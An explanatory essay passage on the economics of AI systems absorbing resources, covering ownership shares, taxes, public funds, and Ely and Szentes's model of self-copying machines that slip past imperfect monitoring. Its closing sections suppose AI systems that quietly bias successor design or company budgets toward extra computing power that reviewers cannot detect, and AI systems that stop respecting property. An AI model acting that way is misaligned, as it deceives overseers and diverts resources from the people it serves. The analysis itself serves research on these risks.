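It would also be hard to recognise a closed machine economy from the outside. Economists' "turnpike theorems" show that the best route to a distant goal mostly follows the path of fastest growth, as a driver on a long trip stays on the motorway until near the end. A society that planned to enjoy its wealth in fifty years might spend most of that time building machines that build machines. It would differ from Alexander's two companies if people still owned the machines when the time came to stop.

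### When machines help people and when they compete

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has a model that covers both people and machines. Economists usually treat people as the ones who consume and machines as things people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes them in the same way. Both use up part of what the economy makes, in order to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and both supply work:

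$$X_h+X_m=F(A_hL_h,\;A_mL_m,\;T)$$

The left side is everything people absorb, $X_h$, such as food and schooling, plus everything machines absorb, $X_m$, such as electricity and spare parts. The right side is total output, which depends on how much work people and machines do ($L_h$ and $L_m$), how productive each is ($A_h$ and $A_m$), and a fixed factor $T$, such as land or energy. The model has no term for why anyone wants anything, so it is the same whether the machines' spending is final or derived demand.

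Korinek looks at all the combinations of human and machine populations that such an economy could sustain. If machines are not very productive, more machines leave less for people. If a machine needs 10 units of upkeep a year and adds 6 units of output, the other 4 must come out of someone else's share. If it adds 15, the 5 left over allow both machines and people to multiply.

The fixed factor limits this, because each new machine has less land and energy to work with than the one before. Suppose that $N$ machines produce $200\sqrt{N}$ units a year and each still needs 10 units of upkeep. Leaving out what people produce themselves, the results are:

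| Machines | Output | Upkeep | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 225 | 3,000 | 2,250 | 750 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

People who owned the machines and wanted to live as well as possible would stop at 100. An AI owner that wanted as many machines as possible would continue to 400. Output would double on the way, and people would get nothing from the machines. (For a model that works out such a case in detail, see "A model in which machines crowd out human consumption".)

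How an economy develops depends on who controls its resources. Machines could legally gain control of more resources by starting with property, producing more, or waiting longer before spending. They could also do so illegally, by outwitting people or using force. Korinek cites the computer virus as an example of a machine that absorbs resources without being conscious. It uses other people's processors and electricity, though nobody has granted it any rights.

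### Korinek's signs in today's economy

Korinek lists several developments that would fit a growing role for machines:

- The things machines need most get more expensive. In 2018 his examples were programmers and land in Silicon Valley.
- Labour's share of income falls.
- The goods machines buy get cheaper faster than the goods people buy, so the economy seems to grow faster from the machines' side.
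- The technology sector accumulates more and more of the economy's resources.

The second and fourth signs are easy to find in 2026. The US labour share is at a record low. According to an article from the Darden School of Business, technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, while the largest cloud companies are expected to invest more than $1 trillion in 2026. The two figures cover slightly different spending, but that difference is far too small to explain the increase.

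Prices are harder to interpret, because nearly any change in the price of chips would fit either the first sign or the third. Memory, for example, costs about four and a half times as much as a year ago, which fits the first sign and contradicts the third. The labour share also began to fall decades before AI could do much work, so none of the signs is specific to AI.

Korinek (2019) checks this more directly in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* by dividing national spending between people and machines. In the second quarter of 2018, household consumption was 68% of US GDP, investment was 18%, and government spending, which he counts as shared, was 17%. (The total exceeds 100% because the country imported more than it exported.) Household consumption is still around 70%, so machines have not yet taken a visibly larger share.

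However, the investment figure includes new houses, which people live in. It also leaves out the electricity and rented servers that firms buy for AI systems, just as it leaves out the baker's flour. Korinek thinks most of what intelligent machines absorb is left out of the accounts in this way. If AI companies ever sold mainly to one another, the change might take time to appear in national accounts.

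### How people could get richer while owning less

Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (August 2026) shows how the human ownership share, the fraction of all productive wealth that belongs to people, could fall close to zero while people get steadily richer.

Let people's wealth be $W$ and all productive wealth be $K$, so that the human ownership share is $s=W/K$. Wealth earns a return of $r$ a year. People consume a fraction $c$ of their wealth and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows at $r-c$. If total wealth grows at $g$, their share changes at the rate

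$$\frac{\dot s}{s}=r-c-g$$

If $g=r$, the return cancels out and the share shrinks at the rate $c$. When people consume 3% of their wealth a year, the share halves every $\ln 2/0.03\approx 23$ years.

The rate of return makes a great difference to how well people live. At a return of 20%, people who spend 3% of their wealth each year still see it grow by 17%. After 23 years they have about 50 times as much as at the start, in an economy about 100 times as large, so their share has halved. Most people would gladly accept that loss, because someone who began with $100,000 and spent $3,000 in the first year could by then spend about $150,000 a year.

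Average human wealth could grow fiftyfold without most people owning much of it. Someone who began with nothing would still have nothing apart from wages, which Restrepo expects to become a negligible share of income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini coefficients of 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything.

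The result changes if $r$ is larger than $g$. With a return of 20% and growth of 16%, people who consume 3% of their wealth would see their share rise by about 1% a year. They keep their share as long as $r$ exceeds $g$ by at least the fraction they consume. The economist Thomas Piketty popularized this gap as a reason rich families pull ahead of people who live on wages. Here the gap would protect only people who own something.

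### How long it would take

Total wealth can grow at the full rate of return only if nearly everyone reinvests nearly everything. If people own the whole economy and consume 3% of it a year, total wealth grows at 17% and their share stays at 100%. People's share therefore halves every 23 years only in an economy where AI owners already hold most of the wealth.

If AI systems that own wealth reinvest all their returns, while people earn the same return but consume 3% of their wealth each year, the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth halves every 23 years. If people start with 1,000 times as much, the AI systems catch up after ten halvings, or about 230 years. They would catch up much sooner if they also earned a higher return, say 25% when people earned 20%.

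| People's starting wealth, compared with AI owners' | Years until equal, same return | Years until equal, AI owners earn 5 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | 230 | 86 |
| 100 times as much | 154 | 58 |
| 10 times as much | 77 | 29 |

So saving alone would transfer the economy to AI owners very slowly. People would lose it within a lifetime only if they gave AI owners a large amount of wealth at the start, let them keep their earnings from work, or got much lower returns on investment than AI owners did. An ordinary person could avoid the lower returns by buying shares in whatever the AI owners were investing in, if those shares were for sale.

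### Why land and energy matter

The comforting part of Sharma's result, that people get rich while their share shrinks, assumes that they can buy more of everything. Suppose people rent their farmland and rents rise with the economy at 20% a year. Their spending grows at 17%, so the amount of land they can afford falls by about 3% a year. After 23 years they can afford only half as much land, and may have half as much bread even if they have fifty times as much software.

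Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, uses this point against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that even a minute share of income would be a fortune in an enormously rich economy. Pueyo answers that such a share might buy very little food if growth happened mostly online while food stayed scarce. He notes that demand for crops as fuel played a role in recent famines. Drivers in rich countries could pay more for maize than the people who ate it, even though they didn't want anybody to go hungry.

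Much depends on who owns the scarce assets. A family that owns its fields can grow as much food as before, however high rents go, and could become rich by leasing one of them to a data centre. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which the gains from automation depend on people's incomes, their ownership of scarce assets, and whether the same people have both. It also finds that computing power earns a lasting rent only if it stays scarce. Chips could therefore become cheap again after a few years of expanded production, while land stayed expensive.

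Scarcity could also lower the 20% return on building machines, because each new machine adds less as land and energy run short. If the return fell to 2% while people went on consuming 3% of their wealth each year, that wealth would shrink by 1% a year. People would have to spend less or sell land to maintain their spending, and selling land would make them more vulnerable to high rents.

### Who would own such firms

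Alexander raises the best objection to his own story. Since the first companies existed to sell things to people, every chain of orders should lead back to a person. Every chain of shareholders should also lead back to a person, which makes people the "stockholders of last resort". A rich person could fund companies that only sell steel and robots to each other, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to.

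Pueyo thinks competition could remove household shareholders. Firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, the money left after they have paid wages, taxes, interest and dividends and replaced worn-out equipment. A firm that pays dividends to households therefore has less to grow with than one that has no owners or is owned only by other firms. He expects firms without household owners to win over time.

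This is the same arithmetic as in the table, with the same weakness. If paying dividends slows a firm's annual growth by 3 percentage points, a rival with no owners but a thousandth of the capital needs more than two centuries to catch up. A slightly better product could easily offset that difference in growth. Pueyo also doesn't explain why founders would start a firm and give up any claim on it, as they would have to with Bayern's memberless company.

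Firms with human owners can also reinvest everything for decades, since a shareholder who needs cash can sell some shares. If another person buys them, humans still own the same fraction of the firms. That fraction falls only when people as a group want to spend more than firms pay out and sell shares to AI owners to cover the difference.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe how such an economy could arise without AI systems owning anything. A few people might own the whole AI industry and already have everything they want to buy, so that nearly all its profits went back into more AI. Humans would then own 100% of the industry, but most people would be no better off than if humans owned none of it. Growiec and colleagues similarly argue that, for people in a country that imports its AI, it makes no difference whether the profits go to foreign shareholders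 or to the AI systems themselves.

People could also give AI systems property because they thought it was safe. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the robots that become legal persons pledge to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Stock markets do very well because they increasingly consist of industries in which robots serve robots.

### Why they would reinvest everything

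According to cousin_it, AI companies could ultimately be buying growth itself. Each would own some territory, use it to produce goods, and sell the goods to get more territory. Some might still have a few people in charge, but competition would make those firms behave like the others. He compares people to small animals living next to a factory. If they offered the owner a bundle of twigs for the local water, the owner would refuse because other companies would pay more. He thinks this is the most likely future.

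The comparison works for the water but is weaker evidence about competition. Growing at 20% instead of 17% is only a small advantage in any one year, and firms that pay dividends have survived alongside firms that don't for as long as stock markets have existed. The difference would be decisive only if the larger company could take the smaller one's land, and cousin_it does expect these companies to fight.

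AI owners might also have their own reasons to accumulate wealth. Korinek's 2019 slides cite the idea that whatever its final goal, a very intelligent system will find it useful first to protect itself, improve itself and collect resources. But a system that collects resources for a purpose will eventually spend them on it. If an AI owner spent 3% of its wealth each year looking for prime numbers, its wealth would grow no faster than that of people who spent 3% on living. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI owners are more patient than people, and nobody has good evidence on this yet.

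Resources could also go to machines through waste. Alexander worries that if a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each slightly misunderstands what the next one needs, the mine could end up doing something that helps nobody. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy", in which AI agents meet measurable targets and neglect what managers can't measure. The agents use increasing resources and their output looks impressive, but people have fewer things that work. This could happen even if AIs owned nothing. But the firms would be losing money, so shareholders would have good reason to look for the waste, unless checking the agents' work cost more than the waste did.

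### Whether people would allow it

Governments usually compete for companies because companies bring jobs and taxes. A closed machine economy brings no jobs. If it also pays no tax, the host country gets only noise and higher electricity prices, and the votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest that people would oppose it. Alexander describes a ride-hailing program that might survive a ban, because it would pay anyone who ran it on their computer and arresting its programmer would not stop it. But a machine economy also needs steel mills and power stations, which couldn't survive a ban because they can't move to a secret location.

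The strongest reason to host such an economy anyway is probably military. A government that feared its neighbours might want the factories more than the tax revenue, and might hesitate to slow them down by even a few per cent. People could also be outvoted, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, where robots become a majority of voters as well as of customers. This shows how important it is to keep legal personhood separate from the right to vote.

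Growiec and colleagues consider what would happen if people did allow it. As long as AI systems respected human property, there would be two economies side by side, a booming one owned by AI and a nearly stagnant one owned by people. Inequality among people might even fall. But both economies would need energy, land and minerals from the same planet, and the AI systems might eventually stop respecting property. The remedies below assume that they will keep respecting it.

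### Taxing AI owners

Korinek and Lockwood ask how heavily a government should tax an AI system that owns all the capital in an economy. They compare the capital to a tree. Cutting a lot now gives people more this year but leaves a smaller tree.

In their model, each unit of capital becomes $A$ units by the end of the year, including what is left of the original unit. The AI system spends $d$ of these on its own projects. The government takes a fraction $\tau$ of the rest for people to consume, and the AI system reinvests what remains:

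$$C_t=\tau(A-d)K_t,\qquad K_{t+1}=(1-\tau)(A-d)K_t$$

The best tax rate is $\tau=1-\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. A common estimate of $\beta$ is 0.96, which gives a tax of 4%. The rate doesn't depend on the AI system's productivity or preferences. More patient people should tax less and leave more to grow.

A 4% tax takes more than 4% of the year's profit because it applies to the whole stock of capital. If 100 units of capital become 120 after the AI system's own spending, the tax takes 4.8 units, nearly a quarter of the 20-unit gain, and capital still grows by about 15%.

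The rate also depends on how willing people are to wait. The 4% comes from assuming that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people whether they are poor or rich. If they are less willing to go without now to be much richer later, Korinek and Lockwood's formula gives about 11%. In the example, that would take 13.2 units, about two-thirds of the gain, and leave growth of about 7%. The higher rate would bring in more for about the first 13 years and less after that, so people who were hungry at the start would have good reason to choose it.

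Even a low tax would stop the human ownership share from falling. If AI owners' wealth grows at 20% a year and people's at 17%, a yearly tax of 3% on AI owners' wealth makes the two grow equally fast, before people have spent any of the revenue.

The model assumes that the AI system pays its taxes. A real one might avoid them by moving its servers or reporting its profits abroad, and Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens to multiply unless governments cooperate. This is a good reason to heavily tax land and other fixed factors, which nobody can move. Korinek and Lockwood add that taxing land doesn't reduce its supply, because nobody produces it. The revenue would also rise with rents, when people most needed the money. If data centres bid up the rent on a field from $200 to $2,000 a year, a government could take most of the extra $1,800 and give it to people whose food had become more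 expensive.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing computing hardware and robots as capital only once AI systems use much of the economy's output for their own ends. While people are still the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on what people buy, including AI services, because a tax on machines would discourage investment that benefits people. A tax on tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, could be useful during that period. Growiec and colleagues expect it to raise less and less revenue later, because software would be plentiful and most income would go to the owners of scarce hardware.

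### Public funds and Alaska's record

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model for the public investment fund that Imas recommends. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the fund. Since 1982, nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend.

The fund has lasted for half a century, partly because the state constitution forbids politicians to spend the principal. The dividend has had less protection. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on what the legislature decides to spend. Since 2018 Alaska has also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022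 and $1,000 in 2025, far too little to live on.

A fund for AI would face the same pressure, and probably more, because a government that had lost its wage-tax revenue would need the money badly. By Sharma's arithmetic, a fund that pays out 3% of its value a year would also grow more slowly than the wealth of AI owners who pay out nothing, so its share of the economy would gradually shrink unless the government kept adding money to the fund.

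Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which gives each person a right to part of the income from capital. In one version, large firms would have to give some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everybody. To stop firms from avoiding this by moving abroad, their contributions could depend on how much they sold in the country. That would work for a company that sells to people, but firms in a closed machine economy could sell everything to firms elsewhere.

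Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership mainly as insurance. The shares would pay well if AI replaced most workers, just as wages disappeared, and would pay little if AI disappointed and people still had their jobs. The insurance is cheapest to buy early, before everyone knows what the shares are worth.

### Guaranteed incomes

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that people could survive wages that low if they had other income, such as dividends, welfare payments or charity. Korinek suggests a guaranteed income just high enough to live on, and notes that better technology could reduce its cost.

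How the payment rises over time would matter at least as much as its starting level. Suppose a household receives $12,000 a year and spends half on food and housing and half on everything else. Each year food and housing get 10% more expensive while everything else gets 10% cheaper. Average prices hardly change, so a payment linked to them hardly changes either. After ten years, the same food and housing would cost about $15,600 a year, up from $6,000 and more than the whole payment.

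Linking the payment to income from capital would prevent this as long as that income kept up with rents. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a slower increase. They see universal basic capital as having an advantage here, because people's income would rise with the economy without a new vote each time. Under a basic income, other people would still own the machines, and recipients would have to keep winning political support for increases.

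### Reserving land and energy for people

Korinek also suggests reserving some resources for people by giving them restricted property rights. For example, a law could set aside enough farmland and power stations for everyone's food, heating and housing, and forbid their owners to sell or lease them to AI systems. The wheat would then go to people no matter what price an AI system offered. In the table of machines and upkeep, this would mean that machines could not use part of the fixed factor.

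This would directly address the way a relative loss becomes an absolute one. But a farmer who could have made a fortune by selling land to a data centre would have to keep growing wheat, and the economy would grow more slowly. Korinek's other suggestion, steering research in a better direction, could shrink the reserve that people need. For instance, a cheaper way to grow food indoors would free farmland for other uses, but only if it didn't need much electricity.

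The restriction on selling is essential, as the history of Native American reservations shows. In 1887 Congress began to divide many of them into individual plots, which owners could eventually sell. Native Americans' land fell from about 138 million acres that year to about 48 million by 1934. Some owners sold because they needed money or couldn't pay the property tax, and the government sold much of the other lost land to settlers as "surplus". Growiec and colleagues want to make shares in universal basic capital impossible to sell to prevent similar losses. But Congress had promised the reservations to their inhabitants in treaties, and it broke up the land anyway when enough voters wanted it.

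## A model in which machines crowd out human consumption

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which human consumption falls to zero even though people own all the firms and electricity and can unplug any machine. The machines own nothing and want nothing. Consumption falls because buyers can't quite tell which machines make too many copies of themselves.

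The result holds even though the human ownership share stays at 100% throughout, so neither a ban on AI property nor a rule against selling land to AI systems would help.

### Machines that make machines and bread

The economy uses machines and electricity to make new machines and bread, which stands for the goods people consume. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each firm runs one machine, which wears out after one generation. A machine that gets $e$ units of electricity produces $f(e)$ units of output. More electricity means more output, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, and there is a limit to what one machine can make.

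The firm decides how much electricity its machine gets, and the machine's software decides what to make with it. A single number, $h$, describes the software. The machine puts its first $h$ units of output into new machines, which run exact copies of its own software, and makes bread with whatever is left:

$$\text{new machines}=\min\{f(e),h\},\qquad \text{bread}=f(e)-\min\{f(e),h\}$$

The efficient machine has $h=1$, so it replaces itself exactly once.

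Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets $e$ units produces $f(e)=4e/(1+e)$ units of output. With 100 machines, each gets one unit of electricity and makes two units of output, one machine to replace itself and one loaf of bread. People eat 100 loaves per generation, the most this economy can sustain. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit and makes only enough to replace itself, so there is no bread. Korinek's model has a similar limit.

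If a loaf, a machine and a unit of electricity each cost $1, firms break even. Each firm pays $2 for a machine and a unit of electricity, then sells a new machine and a loaf for $2. The people who own the electricity earn $100 and spend it on all 100 loaves.

### When buyers can read the software

Suppose a copying error produces a machine with $h=1.5$. With one unit of electricity, it makes one and a half machines and half a loaf. If every machine sells for $1 whatever its software, the firm still takes in $2 and has no reason to object. The variant would multiply by 1.5 each generation, so it would go from one in a thousand machines to half the stock in about 17 generations.

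If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay anything for such a machine. Its owner would then spend $1 on electricity to get half a loaf, worth 50 cents, and would be better off leaving the machine unplugged, so it would make no copies. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these can keep out every machine that overproduces machines.

Transparency makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If buyers expect an overproducer's copies to sell for $1, they will pay $1 for the overproducer too, even though each generation uses electricity worth more than the bread it makes. The price then depends on what the next buyer will pay, like the price of the joke cryptocurrency that Truth Terminal promoted.

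### When buyers cannot

If nobody can tell machines apart, they all sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity, so overproducers always spread. Ely and Szentes call an outcome stable if a small number of variant machines can't outgrow the rest. They show that in the only stable outcome, machines make only machines. In the example, 300 machines replace themselves each generation. The price of electricity is zero because nobody can use it to make anything people want, so the people who own all of it have no income.

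This is a problem for the first step of the purchasing-power argument, the claim that firms produce for whoever can pay. People are the only final customers in this economy. Machines and electricity are free, so a firm that could bake a single loaf would profit, but no machine on sale can bake one.

The total collapse also depends on the seemingly unrealistic assumption that people can't write new software or restore an old version. In a real economy, somebody would probably have a backup of the efficient software and could make a fortune with it.

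People would also notice a shortage long before the bread ran out. Ely and Szentes say that letting people throw away surplus machines would not change the result much, but in the example it makes the decline gradual. If every machine made 1.01 copies and people scrapped the surplus, they would lose about 1% of their bread. At 1.5 copies they would lose 40%, and at two copies about two-thirds. The absolute loss becomes large, but people could respond to it at any point.

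### Why almost seeing inside is not enough

In one version of the model, buyers have almost perfect information about a machine's software. Before buying a machine, they see a count of the machines its parent made, and this count may be slightly wrong. Ely and Szentes conclude that however small the error, the efficient outcome is unstable and the only stable one has no bread.

Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1, and that errors become steadily less likely as they grow, with the probability falling to zero at 0.1. An ordinary machine then gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1, and buyers treat any reading in that range as normal. A reading above 1.1 shows that a machine is an overproducer. Suppose people then destroy all its copies, which is the worst that could happen to it.

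| Copies the variant makes | Chance of detection | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

A variant that makes 10% too many machines soon dies out, but one that makes 1% too many spreads. This is because a deviation one-tenth the size has one-tenth the copying advantage but only one-hundredth the chance of being detected. There is therefore always some deviation small enough that its copying advantage outweighs the risk of detection.

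In general, if errors can be as large as $a$ and $G(x)$ is the chance that an error is no larger than $x$, the average number of surviving copies is at least

$$h\,G(1+a-h)$$

This equals 1 for the efficient machine. Its slope at that point is $G(a)-g(a)$, where $g(a)$ is the density of errors at the edge of the range. Every error is at most $a$, so $G(a)=1$. If errors taper off smoothly, $g(a)=0$, so the slope is 1 and a machine gains by making slightly more than one copy.

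The result depends on this tapering, so it does not hold for every kind of slight opacity. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch 5% of the machines that make 1.01 copies, and the variant would die out. The assumption is reasonable, though, because real measurement errors usually do taper off.

### How long the takeover would take

If prices did not check it at all, a variant that made 1.01 machines per generation would go from one in a thousand to half the stock in

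$$\frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.01}\approx 694\ \text{generations}$$

With the monitoring in the table, the fastest-spreading variant would need about 1,400 generations. If readings were ten times more accurate, it would make only about 1.0001 copies and would need about 138,000 generations. Better monitoring can therefore delay the change for a very long time, but it doesn't affect which outcome is stable.

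How many years that takes depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count each cycle of training and deploying a model as a generation, and they put its length at three months to a year. At three months each, 694 generations would take about 170 years and 1,400 would take 350. Software that copied itself every hour would need about a month for 694 generations, but machines that have to build hardware can't reproduce nearly that fast.

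Once most machines made 1.01 copies, buyers would presumably come to see that as normal, and a variant that made 1.02 could start to spread in the same way.

### Returns to scale and better contracts

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about an earlier draft, suggests dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. He thinks rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. That would probably reduce the number of machines, but it seems unlikely to preserve bread production. The fixed supply of electricity already makes each additional machine less productive, and overproducers still outcompete other machines because they copy themselves faster.

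Cowen's suggestion of richer contracts between people and machines is more promising. He interprets the draft as saying that people can only destroy a variant if they detect it. If machines responded to rewards, people could pay them according to the readings. The machines in the model don't respond to anything, but people could still use the readings better than the market does.

Buyers ignore differences between readings within the normal range. A reading of 1.09 is more likely than a reading of 1.00 to come from an overproducer, but when overproducers are extremely rare, buyers have no reason to pay less because of it. A regulator could still act on the difference. Suppose it scrapped 10% of the copies from a machine with a reading of 1.00, and one percentage point more for each additional 0.01. An ordinary machine would keep 0.900 copies on average. A machine that made 1.01 copies would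 lose 11% of them and keep 0.899, so it would slowly disappear.

This would be expensive, because the regulator would scrap about a tenth of all new machines, and nearly all of those scrapped would be harmless. The rule would also need tuning, because this version slightly favours machines that make too few copies. But the rule suggests that the readings contain enough information to stop the takeover, and that competitive prices don't reflect that information.

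Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. In practice, they could pool readings from machines with the same software, because anyone can check whether two programs are identical without understanding either of them. Averaging the readings from 10,000 such machines would make a 1% excess obvious. The excess would be harder to detect if each copy's software differed slightly from its parent's.

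### Who decides which systems get copied

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object more generally to the idea that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They are responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour such systems. They agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, because systems vary, some spread more than others, and later ones inherit features from earlier ones. But dog breeding meets those conditions too, and breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs.

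Boudry and Friederich think the key question is who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop, release and discontinue, much as people decide which dogs have puppies. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. When domesticated animals are dangerous, as some fighting dogs are, it is because people bred them to be.

In Ely and Szentes's model, people control the electricity but not which software gets copied, because each machine installs its own software on the machines it makes. If the firm chose the software for each new machine, overproducers could not spread. The domestication reply is therefore a strong objection to the model as long as companies keep that choice.

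Boudry and Friederich also point out that engineers often redesign AI systems from scratch or borrow ideas from competitors. A variant with a 1% advantage needs hundreds of generations of faithful copying to become common. If a company replaces its whole system every year or so, the variant will probably vanish before then.

The reply is weaker when breeders can't see the trait they need to control. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks today's systems are still firmly under breeders' control. He also argues that many users with different preferences don't amount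 to blind selection, since thousands of separate breeders produced the many kinds of dogs.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding could go wrong, because people would have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says it was also true for the thousands of years in which breeders shaped dogs without knowing anything about genetics.

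Ely and Szentes's model helps explain when the breeders' method works. A breeder who always picks the calmest puppies puts some selection pressure on even slight excess aggression. A breeder who rejects only dogs that bite lets slightly more aggressive dogs through each time. Buyers in the model act like the second breeder, and the regulator's rule is closer to the first.

### What selection did to twenty arithmetic agents

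*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection can change a trait nobody has priced. The researchers set up markets of 20 AI agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. The researchers replaced agents that ran out of money with new ones whose instructions were altered copies of a successful agent's.

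In one market, every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong, and each token an agent wrote cost one unit. Agents started with 1,000 units and wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so at that rate a typical agent would go bankrupt after five rounds. By the last round, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, and one surviving set of instructions included the line "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because agents that didn't write out their reasoning made more mistakes.

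The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know how the market paid, got no feedback and had no memory. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose to 67%, though the rise was not statistically significant, so rewriting instructions does not explain the collapse.

When the market instead fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. This supports Boudry and Friederich, because the bad trait became less common in a market that punished it. The experiment also shows that human control of the rules isn't enough if the rules leave out something people care about. The experiment is only indirect evidence for Ely and Szentes's model, since no agent copied itself or made anything that another agent could use.

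### When being useful helps an AI system spread

Lo and Zhao's model gives more reason for hope about imperfect monitoring. Its AI systems either use some of their resources to help people or put all their resources into replicating. Occasionally a shock, such as a hardware failure, hits all the systems of one family at once. People then restore some of them and try to favour those that have helped.

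Suppose a shock hits in 2% of generations and helping uses 5% of a system's resources. If people always restore the right systems and no system can restore itself, selection favours families that help 40% of the time. If people judge correctly only 90% of the time, the favoured rate falls to about 28%. If systems can also restore themselves a fifth as well as people can, it falls to about 3%.

Selection favours AI systems that always help if people also reward them in normal times, and if the extra reward for helping, after allowing for people's mistakes, is at least as large as what the systems give up to help. So people don't need perfect information in this case, as long as they judge well enough and the AI systems still depend on them.

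The two models differ mainly in how people use what they see. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers treat every machine in the normal range alike. In Lo and Zhao's, people make mistakes but favour systems that seem helpful. However, judging AI systems takes effort, and everyone benefits when somebody else does it. Lo and Zhao find that people may therefore stop judging them, and helpful systems would then lose their advantage.

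### What would choose the split in a real economy

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines divide their output between copies of themselves and goods for people. In 2026, people mostly make the equivalent decision. The boards of the large cloud companies decide how much to spend on data centres, and Micron's managers decide how much memory to make for phones. If a machine made 10% too many machines, the excess would show up in the company's accounts, and shareholders could replace the machine.

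Robots that build robots would be the most literal version of the model. Ely and Szentes also mention a present-day example, using AI to train AI. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies how this could become a form of evolution in which the traits of AI systems depend on how successfully earlier systems design and spread their descendants.

Suppose an AI system helps to design its successor and slightly favours designs that need more computing power than customers' tasks require. If the successor inherits that preference, it will pass it on too. Reviewers can count the servers but might not be able to tell whether the last 1% were necessary. An AI system that managed a company's budget could similarly spend a little too much on AI services and too little on the company's products.

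Neither system would spread in the way the model requires unless its bias also led people to make more copies of it. A company whose AI wastes 1% of its computing power has slightly higher costs than its rivals, so competition should work against it. The bias would help the system spread only if the extra computing power went to running more copies of it, or to training successors that inherited the bias, and if the people paying for it could not tell they were getting less for their money.
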